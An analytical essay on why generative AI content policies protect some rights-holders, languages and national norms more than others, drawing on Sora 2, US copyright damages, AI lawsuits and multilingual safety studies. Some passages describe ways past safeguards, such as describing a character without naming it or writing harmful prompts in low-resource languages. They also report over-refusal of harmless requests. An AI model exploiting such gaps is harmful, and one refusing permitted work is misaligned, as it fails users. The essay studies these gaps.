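# Why generative AI content policies protect some countries' rights-holders, languages and norms more than others

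## What a content policy is and how its protection can be unequal

A content policy is the set of rules a generative AI company makes about what its models may produce, together with the training, filters and complaint procedures that put those rules into effect. Such policies cover weapons instructions, sexual images, hate speech, private data and other people's copyrighted work. A company usually applies one policy in every country where it sells the product, but the protection is still uneven.

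At the end of September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that made short videos from written descriptions. (OpenAI has since decided to discontinue it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).) The Japanese news site ITmedia tested it with some famous names. "Snow White" triggered a warning about the platform's safety standards, while "Dragon Ball" and "Demon Slayer", two Japanese series, were accepted, according to Automaton's *Why are Disney and Marvel protected, but Japanese IPs aren’t?*

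Protection can also vary by language. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three small open models the same harmful requests in 23 languages. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 92.7% of them in English and 20.8% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and Benin. Researchers call this kind of difference a cross-lingual safety gap.

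### The layers a request passes through

When a user asks a video generator for a clip of Goku, the hero of Dragon Ball, eating noodles, seven layers of policy affect the result. The developer settled three of them before the user typed anything.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long document on how its assistant should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) deals with copyright in a single sentence: the assistant "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful. The worked examples are a request for song lyrics and a request to get round a newspaper's paywall. (OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other subjects.) The rule names no country or company, so on paper it protects Goku and Snow White equally. Protection can still be unequal because of the default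 a rule sets for people who have never contacted the company. When Sora 2 launched, a character stayed available until its owner objected, as Barkin (2025) describes in *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate*, and the rule did nothing for an owner who had never heard of it.

The next layer is the choice of training data, which determines what the model can draw. OpenAI trained Sora 2 on public internet material and on data from partners, users and its own staff. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes safety filtering of that data for harmful or sensitive content, with no mention of filtering for copyright. The model will recognisably reproduce a series with thousands of clips and fan drawings online but not an obscure one, so owners of famous works are less protected at this layer. A developer could also leave out the catalogue of a studio that it fears or has a contract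 with, and outsiders would have trouble finding out.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline forbidden requests. Developers give it example requests with the answers they want, and hope that it generalises to other requests. Many image products also rely on this training, because they use a language model to interpret the prompt before the generator draws it. ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI's image generator of April 2026, has a mode that reasons before it draws, and OpenAI trained that mode to turn forbidden requests into harmless ones. On prompts written to provoke violations, 6.7% of its images broke the rules, against 22.0% in the ordinary mode, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). But developers do most of their safety training in English. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) searched several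 models for the internal signal that accompanies an English refusal, and found little of it when harmful prompts were in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. A user who asks for Goku in Hausa may therefore be less likely to be refused than one who asks in English.

The prompt filter is a separate program that checks the request before the generator starts. It can be a blocklist of names or a classifier, a model that sorts prompts into allowed and forbidden; Sora 2 had both. A blocklist covers only the names and spellings that someone thought to include. For example, Goku's full name in Japanese characters, 孫悟空, is also the name of the Monkey King, the hero of a sixteenth-century Chinese novel that anyone may adapt. A filter that blocks only "Goku" in Latin letters therefore misses the Japanese spelling, but adding that spelling would also block requests for the public-domain Monkey King from everyone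 who writes his name that way.

After generation, the output filter checks the finished picture or video. This check is needed because a user can describe a character without naming it, for example as a boy with spiky black hair in an orange martial-arts suit. OpenAI tested the filters of ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 685 images that broke its rules. The prompt layer alone would have caught 77.2% of them, the image layer 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. If the image layer fails to recognise a character, only the weaker prompt layer is left, and a plain description may get past it. Nobody outside the company can tell how often this happens or whose characters are affected, because OpenAI gives no figures for copyrighted characters in the Images 2.0 results, and its published tests of Sora 2 covered sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism.

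Geoblocking switches a function off for users in particular countries, which a service can infer from an internet address, a phone number or an app-store account. The service can refuse a request or withhold the finished video. The block depends on where the user is, regardless of where the work comes from. A block in Japan would stop users there from generating Goku but not users in Brazil, so geoblocking suits a government that wants its law obeyed at home better than it suits a studio.

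The last layer, the complaint and takedown channel, applies once a clip is already in circulation. OpenAI promised to honour takedown requests from creators who believed that a Sora video infringed their work. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reported that owners could also file a copyright disputes form, but that the company would not act on a blanket request covering everything a studio owned. Filing repeated forms is easier for a studio with a legal department than for a manga artist working alone, who has to find the videos first and may not read English.

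### Three asymmetries and two directions of error

Goku's case is an example of unequal protection between rights-holders, the people or companies that own the copyright in a work or control the use of a likeness. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* found SpongeBob and South Park's Cartman, both American, alongside Pikachu in Sora's early feed, so protection did not divide neatly between American and Japanese rights-holders.

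An asymmetry between languages harms different people. The same request gets a different answer depending on its language, which harms speakers of the less protected language or whoever suffers from the harmful answer. Weaker safeguards in a language do not necessarily mean weaker protection for rights-holders. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of two open models in ten languages by government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, but in most languages the models did best on intellectual property, which in that test meant requests for help with things like piracy and plagiarism, not pictures of characters.

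Content policies also enforce norms about what is offensive, sacred or politically dangerous, and these norms differ between countries. Thai law punishes insults to the king and German law restricts the display of Nazi symbols, while American law allows both. OpenAI checked everything in the Sora feed against one set of "Global Usage Policies". A single worldwide rule applies to all users equally, but it matches some countries' norms more closely than others'.

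A policy can err by protecting too little or by declining harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Tightening a filter tends to reduce the first error but increase the second. Eight days after Sora 2 launched, with new guardrails in place, users were complaining that they could hardly generate anything without a violation notice, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. The Snow White warning may also have been an over-refusal, depending on what the user wanted. Disney owns its 1937 film, but nobody owns the fairy tale, and a filter that works by name blocks both the Grimms' character and Disney's.

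The same people can suffer both errors. Aziz and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.4% of harmless requests in English but 39.8% in Yoruba, where it refused only 43.5% of harmful ones. In Yoruba, the model was almost as likely to refuse a harmless request as a harmful one. Yoruba was an outlier, since the model refused between 5% and 12% of harmless requests in the five other languages with the least web text.

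### Differences in the rules and differences in enforcement

Some unequal treatment is written into the rules themselves, where anyone can read and dispute it. At launch, Sora 2 blocked videos of real people unless they had consented, but it allowed copyrighted characters unless the rights-holder opted out. Reuters had reported the opt-out rule just before the release.

Other differences arise in enforcement, even when the rule is the same for everybody. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", and says that training can lag behind the text, can never cover every situation, and can generalise in ways nobody intended. The Model Spec also describes only the model, not the filters and monitoring around it. Differences in enforcement come to light when someone tests for them, as ITmedia did.

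However, the result of such a test does not identify the cause. Disney had opted out of Sora 2, according to eWeek, so the Snow White warning could have been the rule working as written. The same warning would have appeared if OpenAI had put Disney's characters on a blocklist without being asked, or if its classifier had been trained on more examples of Disney than of Dragon Ball. An opt-out rule makes the cause even harder to identify, because its wording is neutral but its effect depends on who hears about it in time. Studios got only a few days' notice, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*.

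### Legal and technical terms

Under an opt-out policy, a developer can use material until its owner objects, whereas an opt-in policy requires the owner's agreement first. Copyright ordinarily requires opt-in for a video of somebody's character. According to The Spokesman-Review, Warner Bros. told OpenAI that owners "do not need to 'opt out'" to prevent infringement. The Japanese journalist Kiyoshi Tane, cited by Automaton, similarly says that an owner who stays silent has waived no rights and can still sue. Within days of the Sora app's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners finer control over how their characters appeared, including the power to block them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI unveils copyright controls as Disney rejects Sora app* (2025).

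Under copyright law, whether a developer may copy works to train a model is a separate question from who is liable for the model's output, since a lawfully trained model can still produce an infringing picture. Japan and the European Union each have a training exception, a rule that allows copying for training without permission. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School expected many of the cartoon videos that users made with Sora to infringe, and told CNBC that OpenAI was inviting lawsuits (CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025)). CODA, a Japanese association whose members include anime and game studios, asked OpenAI to stop training on members' works and objected to videos that resembled them (Ticong, *Japan's Top Studios Confront OpenAI Over Sora 2 Training Data* (2025)). Filters on prompts and outputs address only the complaint about resemblance. Matthew Sag, who teaches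 copyright law at Emory University, told Fortune (2025) that a company must either filter aggressively to keep Darth Vader out of its videos or make a deal with the character's owner.

Each country also has its own copyright law, and a court generally applies the law of the country where the copying took place. T. S. Eliot died in 1965. Canadian copyright in his work ran out on 1 January 2016, while British copyright lasts until the end of 2035. Vij and colleagues report that the Canadian contributors to the ten-language test encountered this problem with a prompt about *The Waste Land*, which was meant to test for misuse but involved nothing unlawful in Canada. A filter that applies the same rule worldwide will be wrong in one of the two countries.

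A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training and testing, however many people speak it. Aziz and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and Swahili, Amharic, Burmese and Yoruba all fall below it. Cantonese has over 85 million native speakers, but it is mainly spoken and has no standard spelling, and Vij and colleagues could name only one open model whose documentation lists it as a supported language. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of the Indian model Sarvam-30B, describes the cross-lingual safety gap as most acute in models built specially for low-resource languages.

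There are three proposed explanations for unequal protection. The first is legal exposure, meaning that developers protect those who can sue them or get a regulator to act against them. The second is data coverage, meaning that developers protect the works, languages and cultures that their training data, filters and tests happen to include. The third is that developers are guided by the markets they want to sell in, the governments they have to deal with, and their own values.

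## The case that legal exposure decides who is protected

The simplest explanation for unequal protection is that developers protect the people whose lawsuits would be expensive. A Hollywood studio with registered copyrights and lawyers on retainer can cost a developer millions of dollars, while a small animation company in Jakarta or Lagos probably cannot. A developer that responds to this difference will build filters for the studio's characters first and may never build them for the animation company's, even if nobody at the developer has a view about whose characters deserve protection.

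### The expected-cost rule

Put as a rule, a developer blocks a class of outputs when

p × q × L > C + U

The class might be all recognisable pictures of one studio's characters. The term p is the probability that somebody brings a claim over them, which depends on whether the owner notices, can afford a lawyer and can get the developer into a court. If somebody does bring a claim, q is the probability that the developer loses. L is the cost of losing: damages, the owner's legal fees where the court awards them, and the cost of obeying any court order. On the other side, C is the cost of building and running the safeguard. U is forgone usage, meaning the income lost from users who wanted those pictures and from users whose harmless requests the filter blocks by mistake.

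The expected-cost rule resembles a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 for deciding negligence cases, under which a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of an accident times the harm the accident would do. The expected-cost rule is a guess about what companies actually do, whereas Hand's formula prescribes what people should do. The evidence for the rule is indirect because developers do not normally publish such calculations.

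Because a filter seldom stops everything, the developer should compare C + U with only the part of the expected loss that the filter removes. The terms also tend to move together. Famous characters have owners with good lawyers, which raises p, but users also most want to see those characters, which raises U. That could be why SpongeBob and Cartman appeared in Sora's early feed even though Paramount, a large American company, has rights in both. But an outsider can always assume after the fact that U was high, which makes the rule fit any outcome. Testing the rule requires something outsiders can measure, such as whether an owner has registered its works in the United States.

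### What registration is worth in an American court

Copyright exists from the moment somebody writes, draws or films a work. In the United States, an owner can also register the work with the Copyright Office, and the timing of registration largely determines what the owner can recover from an infringer.

A copyright owner who wins in court can claim actual damages plus the infringer's profits from the work. Both require proof, which is hard to produce when a user has made a ten-second clip for fun. The owner can instead claim statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Under section 504 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2025), the court awards between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful. The number of copies does not change the number of awards, so a million clips of one film lead to one award. All the parts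 of a compilation count as a single work.

Section 412 denies statutory damages and legal fees to owners who registered too late. For a published work, the owner must have registered before the infringement began or within three months of first publication, with a few exceptions, such as for works preregistered before release. Congress had stopped making registration compulsory and wanted another way to encourage it, according to the 1976 House report that accompanies the section in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*. The report adds that the rule applies to foreign and domestic works alike. Late registrants can still seek an injunction, actual damages and the infringer's profits.

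Section 411 bars the owner of a "United States work" from suing before registration but places no such bar on foreign works, as the text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States* shows. Congress lifted the requirement for foreign works in 1988, when the United States joined the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. An American studio must therefore register a work before suing over it, while a Japanese studio can sue in an American court without registering, although it stands to win less than if it had registered.

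Registration also affects q. If the owner registered within five years of publication, section 410 makes the certificate prima facie evidence of a valid copyright, so the court accepts that the copyright is valid unless the other side disproves it. An owner without a certificate has to prove the same facts some other way, which gives a developer more to dispute.

Two hypothetical studios each own 150 separate works. Studio A registered all of its works in time, and Studio B, which is Japanese, registered none. A model draws characters from all 300 works, and both studios sue in California.

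| What the studio can get | Studio A (registered) | Studio B (unregistered) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum statutory damages | $112,500 | none |
| Maximum, ordinary infringement | $4.5 million | none |
| Maximum, wilful infringement | $22.5 million | none |
| Actual damages and profits | if proved | if proved |
| Legal fees | at the court's discretion | none |
| Injunction | yes | yes |

To illustrate this effect with invented numbers, suppose that a lawsuit costs either studio $2 million in legal fees, that each can prove a lost licence fee of $1,000 per work, and that the developer has a 40% chance of losing. Studio A is quite likely to sue, so p is 0.5. If the court awards the ordinary maximum and makes the developer pay A's legal fees, L is $6.5 million and the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.4 × $6.5 million, or $1.3 million. Studio B would have to spend $2 million to win $150,000, so it probably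 won't sue. Its p is 0.05, and the expected cost is $3,000. If the filter and the lost usage together cost $200,000 per studio, the developer blocks A's characters but not B's.

Courts do not often award the maximum of $150,000 per work. The most common award is $750 per work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). At that rate, Studio A would do better to claim its lost licence fees, as B has to. Its L would then be $2.15 million, nearly all of it legal fees, and the expected cost would be $430,000, which still justifies the filter. In this example, the right to recover legal fees matters more than the $150,000 maximum.

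Both studios can seek injunctions, which narrows the difference. If losing to Studio B meant retraining the model for $10 million, the expected cost of ignoring B would rise to about $203,000, and the developer would block both sets of characters. But a court might only order the developer to stop producing B's characters, and the developer could comply by building the filter it had earlier declined to build.

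The example's weak point is that adding a name to an existing blocklist costs a developer almost nothing, so C is close to zero and even a small legal risk should be enough to justify blocking. A developer that blocks Snow White but not Goku must either want the usage that Goku brings or never have thought of him, and only the first explanation fits the rule.

The law also favours registered owners, whatever their nationality. A Japanese publisher with an American distributor may well have registered its main series in time, which would put it in the same position as Disney on damages. An American illustrator who never registered anything is worse off than Studio B, because she cannot sue until she registers. If legal exposure decides who is protected, filters should track copyright registration more closely than the owner's country.

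### The Anthropic book settlement

Most individual authors are in a worse position than either studio. Someone with one registered novel could win at most $150,000, and would probably get a few thousand dollars, in a lawsuit that costs far more. A class action avoids this problem because a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the lawyers take their fees from the money they recover. This raises p for owners who would never sue alone, but the court must be able to decide all the claims together, so the class needs a clear boundary.

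In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, registration set much of that boundary. Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In a June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup, who first had the case, put the number at more than seven million copies. He held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

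On 20 July 2026 his successor, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, approved a settlement of $1.5 billion for 482,460 listed works, or about $3,100 per work. She awarded the lawyers $101.6 million of the $187.5 million they requested. After those fees and other costs, about $2,855 per listed work remains, not counting interest. Statutory damages at trial for the same works would have ranged from $362 million, at $750 each, to $72.4 billion, at the maximum for wilful infringement. The upper figure was probably never realistic because, as the judge pointed out, a verdict that large can itself violate due process. Still, it helps explain why Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion to avoid a jury.

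To be listed, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a US registration made within five years of publication. The owner also had to have registered it before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. These conditions closely follow sections 410 and 412, so every listed work had a presumption of validity and a claim to statutory damages. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) between the authors and Anthropic required Anthropic to pay another $3,000 for each listed work beyond 500,000, and nothing for unregistered books.

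Eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, were among the objectors who asked for a wider class. Martínez-Olguín overruled them on grounds unrelated to nationality. Owners of unlisted works were not class members, so they had no standing to object. In her view they also lost nothing, because the settlement left their claims intact. The registration test meant that the owners of all the class works could use their certificates as evidence and seek statutory damages.

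This answer is legally correct but does not help the publishers much. The owner of an unregistered Italian novel can sue Anthropic in California, but can claim only actual damages and profits, not statutory damages or legal fees. If a court measured the loss by the price of the book, the claim would be worth less than the cost of filing it.

The 482,460 listed works equal about 7% of the seven million copies, but a larger share of the separate books, because the copies include duplicates. The figures therefore don't show that 93% of authors got nothing. The class also included foreign authors whose books had US registrations. One of them, Esquivel, who lives in Mexico, told the court that she had been unable to understand the settlement notice and that there was no Spanish translation. The judge let her leave the settlement after the deadline, partly for that reason. The order lists only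 American and Canadian newspapers and magazines as carrying the notice.

The bigger limitation is that the case was about how Anthropic acquired the books. Anthropic said it had not used either pirate collection to train any language model it had released commercially. The authors kept all their claims over what the models produce. A developer can avoid a similar bill by buying its books, without changing its output filters. The settlement is therefore strong evidence that registration determines who collects, but it doesn't show much about which outputs developers block.

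### The studios' suits against Midjourney and MiniMax

The film studios' cases bear more directly on content policy because they concern pictures and videos of characters. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an American company whose models turn text into images, on 11 June 2025. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) describes this as the first case by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company. The complaint's examples include the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". Warner Bros. later sued Midjourney too, and the court joined the two cases.

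The studios accuse Midjourney of direct infringement (copying their works itself) and secondary infringement (being responsible for its users' copying). In Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the studios describe the infringement as "willful and systematic". If they prove wilfulness, the cap on statutory damages rises from $30,000 to $150,000 per work.

The case has not reached trial, but it is already expensive. In American litigation, each side must give the other relevant documents and data before trial, a stage called discovery. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge approved a protocol for Midjourney's training data on 29 September 2026. Midjourney must find all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. It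 must then copy them, with their captions and metadata, into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, and the studios can question that person.

Midjourney bears these costs even if it wins. The simple form of the rule leaves them out, because it multiplies every loss by q. Writing D for the cost of defending a case, the better version is

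p × (D + q × L) > C + U

A large D helps owners who can credibly threaten to sue, even on a doubtful claim. It does less for small owners, because discovery burdens plaintiffs too. In the Midjourney case, the two sides are splitting the cost of transferring and storing the data. The court has ordered the studios to produce some data on their own use of AI, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Disney can handle these demands more easily than a manga artist working alone.

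The main open question in the case is whether Midjourney is liable for its users' infringement. In March 2026, in a case between the internet provider Cox and Sony Music, the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Midjourney argues that this ruling defeats the studios' contributory infringement claim because there is no evidence that it encouraged users to make infringing pictures, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Judge Kronstadt had not decided the motion by mid-October, according to PayAuthors. A win for Midjourney would reduce its legal exposure but leave the direct infringement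 claim in place.

In the other case, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing a group of companies that do business as MiniMax and run the video generator Hailuo AI. One company is in Shanghai and another, Nanonoble, is in Singapore, which made it hard to start the case. Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the studios were still trying to deliver the complaint, and had to persuade the judge that the usual 90-day limit did not apply to defendants abroad. Nanonoble then asked the court to dismiss the case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims* (2026) explains that the company argued, among other things, that it had trained its models outside the United States, beyond the reach of American copyright law. It also relied on the Cox ruling.

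The judge refused to dismiss the case on Friday 22 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) summarises the reasons. The court found that the defendants had enough of a connection with the United States because they had applied to register MINIMAX as a trademark there. It held that the studios had plausibly alleged infringement both in training and in the "near perfect likenesses" that Hailuo produced. The contributory claim survived because the defendants had used the studios' characters to advertise Hailuo and had paid Instagram users to do the same. They marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". At this stage a court decides only whether the allegations would amount to infringement if true, and the studios still have to prove them.

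A foreign developer's legal exposure in America depends partly on how much it wants to do business there, so a company that sells only at home could ignore the damages set out in section 504 of the US Copyright Act. Even if the studios won in California, they might struggle to collect in Shanghai. They can also bargain collectively without a judgment, as their trade body, the Motion Picture Association, did when it reached an agreement with the Chinese company ByteDance.

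Both cases fit the idea that rich American owners are the ones who sue, but they fit less well with the idea that developers respond by blocking. If the studios' allegations are right, Midjourney drew famous characters for anyone who asked, even though it was in the same country as the studios' lawyers. MiniMax carried on after receiving a letter that documented the infringements, although ignoring such a letter makes a court more likely to find infringement wilful. Perhaps both companies thought they would win, or that the characters brought in more money than a lawsuit would cost. Either explanation is consistent with the rule, but then high legal exposure alone does not predict protection.

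### Harms that nobody sues over

This explanation works best for copyright, and critics can object that it explains little elsewhere. Suppose a chatbot refuses to give advice on self-harm in English but gives it in Swahili. No studio or registered work is involved, so the difference seems unrelated to lawsuits.

A defender of the explanation can reply that the lack of lawsuits produces the gap. The threat of a lawsuit is real in English. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. A bereaved family in rural Tanzania would have to find a lawyer to sue a Californian company from abroad, or win in a local court and then try to enforce the judgment in the United States, so p is close to zero for Swahili. The developer pays for testing and refusal training in English, where it expects claims, and any protection Swahili speakers get is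 a by-product. On this account, the rule predicts weak safeguards wherever victims cannot sue, in any area of content policy.

The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that a language corresponds to a legal system. A Swahili speaker in Minnesota can sue there for the same damages as her English-speaking neighbour. The developer can give her less weight only because there are few people like her. Some harms also cross borders. If someone gets instructions for a weapon in Yoruba and uses the weapon in Chicago, the developer faces the same lawsuit as if the instructions had been in English. If legal exposure drives the language gap, the gap should be smaller for such requests than for self-harm advice. A safety test could check this by sorting its prompts by where the victims would be.

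Over-refusal, such as Qwen2.5-7B's frequent refusal of harmless requests in Yoruba, is harder to explain by legal exposure. Refusing a harmless request reduces usage and prevents no lawsuit, so a company following the expected-cost rule would not choose to do it in any language. Low legal risk may explain why nobody paid to improve the model's Yoruba, but it cannot explain why the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests fairly well in English and so badly in Yoruba.

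## The case that data coverage decides it

Qwen2.5-7B may have confused harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba simply because its training data contained too little Yoruba. On this explanation, developers worked with the text, training examples, filters and testers they could get, most of which were English, and nobody decided to protect Yoruba speakers less than English speakers.

### Web text

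Language models learn mainly from text copied from the web, much of it by Common Crawl. In one crawl from March 2026, 41% of pages were in English. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language skills in 30 languages, lists page shares alongside numbers of speakers. The last column below divides page share by number of speakers, scaled so that English equals 1.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per speaker (English = 1) |
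|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 4.2 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 3.8 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 | 1.7 |
| English | 1,500 | 41.06 | 1 |
| Korean | 80 | 0.84 | 0.4 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 0.2 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 0.02 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

By this measure, there are about 800 times as many web pages per Icelandic speaker as per Tagalog speaker. Burkert and colleagues point out that the Philippine internet is largely in English, so the gap doesn't mean that Filipinos stay offline. The software that labels pages by language probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, so the true figure for Tamil may be higher.

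African languages have the least text. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb2, a public collection of more than four billion non-English documents, is 13.3% Russian and less than 0.5% African languages combined. Google's MADLAD-400 collection has 239 megabytes of Yoruba for 46 million speakers, or about five bytes per speaker, according to figures in *AfrIFact* (2026).

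Estimates of English's share of the web depend on what one counts. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) puts it at 22% of pages on the million most visited sites, using a program that accounts for multilingual sites. If the lower figure is more accurate, part of the shortage of text in other languages arises when crawlers collect and label pages, and developers could fix that part without anyone writing new text. Common Crawl describes English as overrepresented, and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to submit web addresses.

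A model trained on less text in a language is usually worse at it. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate the same English sentences into 29 languages and back. Translation quality closely followed the logarithm of a language's page share (r = 0.86), so it fell by roughly the same amount with each tenfold drop in share. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), models' accuracy on questions about Britain and the United States was 22 to 24 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English.

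Models differed widely around that average. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all of their British and American knowledge when the questions were in Nigerian languages, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third. These tests measured knowledge and translation, not safety, but they suggest that poor comprehension explains unsafe answers from weaker models better than it explains those from the best ones.

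### Examples of refusals

A model can understand a request in a given language without having seen any example of refusing a similar one in that language. Developers also teach refusals with preference data, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), safety training rarely takes place outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages. The Forum is an industry body that the large American developers set up, so it is in a good position to know how they train their models.

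Public training data is more skewed towards English than the web is. English makes up 57.4% of the volume of datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and mixtures that include English make up another 29.8%, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). English speakers make up 18.5% of the world's population, according to the same paper. These figures cover all kinds of datasets, so the English share of refusal examples could be higher or lower.

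Adding a language is expensive because the usual methods require many good answers in that language and a separate round of training (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Who Bridges Safety?*). Machine translation is a shortcut, but it corrupts some of the examples. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a Hindi project that translated preference data with a large language model and then filtered out the bad translations. Training on 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones. Quality control can therefore make up for having much less data, but only in languages where somebody can do it.

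A developer that skips this work is relying on refusals learned in English to carry over, and they do so only in part.

### The languages that filters support

The filters that check prompts and outputs are often models too, with their own training data. Meta's Llama Guard 3, an open filter from 2024, officially supports English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Google's ShieldGemma filters, released the same year, are for English. A developer can run either on Yoruba text, but has no assurance that the results will be accurate.

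Researchers have built filters for some of the missing languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe SEALGuard, which was trained on Southeast Asian languages using a collection of 266,000 prompts. It beat Llama Guard by 48% at stopping harmful requests in those languages. LionGuard 2 covers languages used in Singapore, including Singlish, the local mixture of English with Malay and Chinese languages. It outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks, and its developers found that adding crudely translated training data made it worse.

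Most companies don't build their own filter from scratch. Mustafa and Wu observe that multilingual safety tools often inherit the language mix of the datasets behind them. A start-up in Berlin that downloads an open filter also gets its gaps in coverage. If the filter handles Yoruba poorly, nobody at the start-up chose that, and quite possibly nobody at the filter's developer did either.

Moderate weaknesses in several layers of safeguards can combine into a large gap between languages. As an invented example, suppose that in English, refusal training stops 90% of harmful requests and the filter catches 80% of the rest, so 2% get through. If the figures in Yoruba are 50% and 40%, then 30% get through. Each layer works about half as well, but the user gets a harmful answer fifteen times as often. The Frontier Model Forum says it remains unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from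 the model, the filters around it or both, and recommends testing them separately.

### Tests and testers

Testing before release could expose these gaps, but the Frontier Model Forum says most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's 7,000 or so languages. AILuminate, one of the better-known benchmarks, covers Chinese, French and English. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind it, plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese.

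Azime and colleagues rated 15 African languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, as fully ready for safety benchmarks, 10 as mostly ready and 33 as emerging. They put the rest of Africa's 2,000 or more languages in the lowest category because FLORES-200, a standard translation test, does not include them. This is reasonable, since nobody can compare models in a language that has no test, but it makes a language missing from one benchmark more likely to be missing from the next.

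Some omissions that disadvantage a language's speakers have little to do with how much text exists in that language. Burkert and colleagues excluded Kurdish from their language test because their linguists needed sentences that were indisputably right or wrong, and Kurdish has two competing standards, two writing systems and no single authority on grammar.

Academic research is similarly concentrated. Lemofouet and colleagues summarise a 2025 review by Yong and co-authors, which covered nearly 300 publications on language model safety and found a growing gap between research on English and on other languages. Even Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much research as English. Lemofouet and colleagues add that there are fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions. Developers borrow methods and test sets from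 this literature, so its gaps can carry over into their products.

Someone also has to write the prompts and judge the answers, and for many languages researchers improvise. Oppong and colleagues' study of four African languages used Google Translate for the first version of the prompts, which co-authors who were native speakers then adapted to local usage. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used two volunteers for each of 38 languages, mostly graduate students the researchers knew.

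Using a language model as the judge saves labour, but the judge can have the same weakness as the model it is judging. The Frontier Model Forum reports that when government institutes ran joint safety tests in ten languages, automated grades differed most from human experts' grades in Japanese and Telugu. Data coverage does not easily explain the Japanese result, because Common Crawl has more pages in Japanese than in French or Spanish.

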